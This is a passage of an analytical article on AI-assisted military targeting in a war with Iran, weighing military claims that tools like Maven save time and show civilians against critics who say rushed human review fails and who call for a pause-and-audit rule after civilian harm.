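The military argues that AI gives people better information and more time. During the war in Iran, Admiral Cooper said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could cut work from hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop. CSIS says Maven shows the locations of friendly forces and civilian populations in the same interface as the target. A commander who can see a nearby crowd may choose a smaller weapon, wait or call off the strike. Faster detection can also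 help in the last moments, as with the shepherd in the drone video.

These benefits are plausible, and some are easy to demonstrate in a single video. They reduce harm in a campaign only if commanders use some of the time they save for checking. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said militaries currently use targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also reports former officials' view that the systems largely worked as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

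Critics therefore doubt that a person's approval is enough. Witnesses argued this to Congress in September, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts expect more errors as people get less time to review AI-derived targets. Experiments on hurried reviewers support that expectation if the quality of the targets stays the same. If the software becomes more accurate, the error rate per target could fall even as the human check weakens. A military that cites human review as a safeguard should be able to show how many errors its reviewers stop.

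Some critics also want a rule for what happens after the check fails. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article for Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Pausing the whole campaign could leave troops exposed and give the enemy time to recover, and an enemy might try to provoke a pause by placing weapons near civilians. A narrower rule would avoid much of this risk. After a strike like the one at Minab, commanders could suspend only planned attacks on fixed sites whose records were equally old until someone had looked at a new image of each, and keep attacking launchers that were about to fire.
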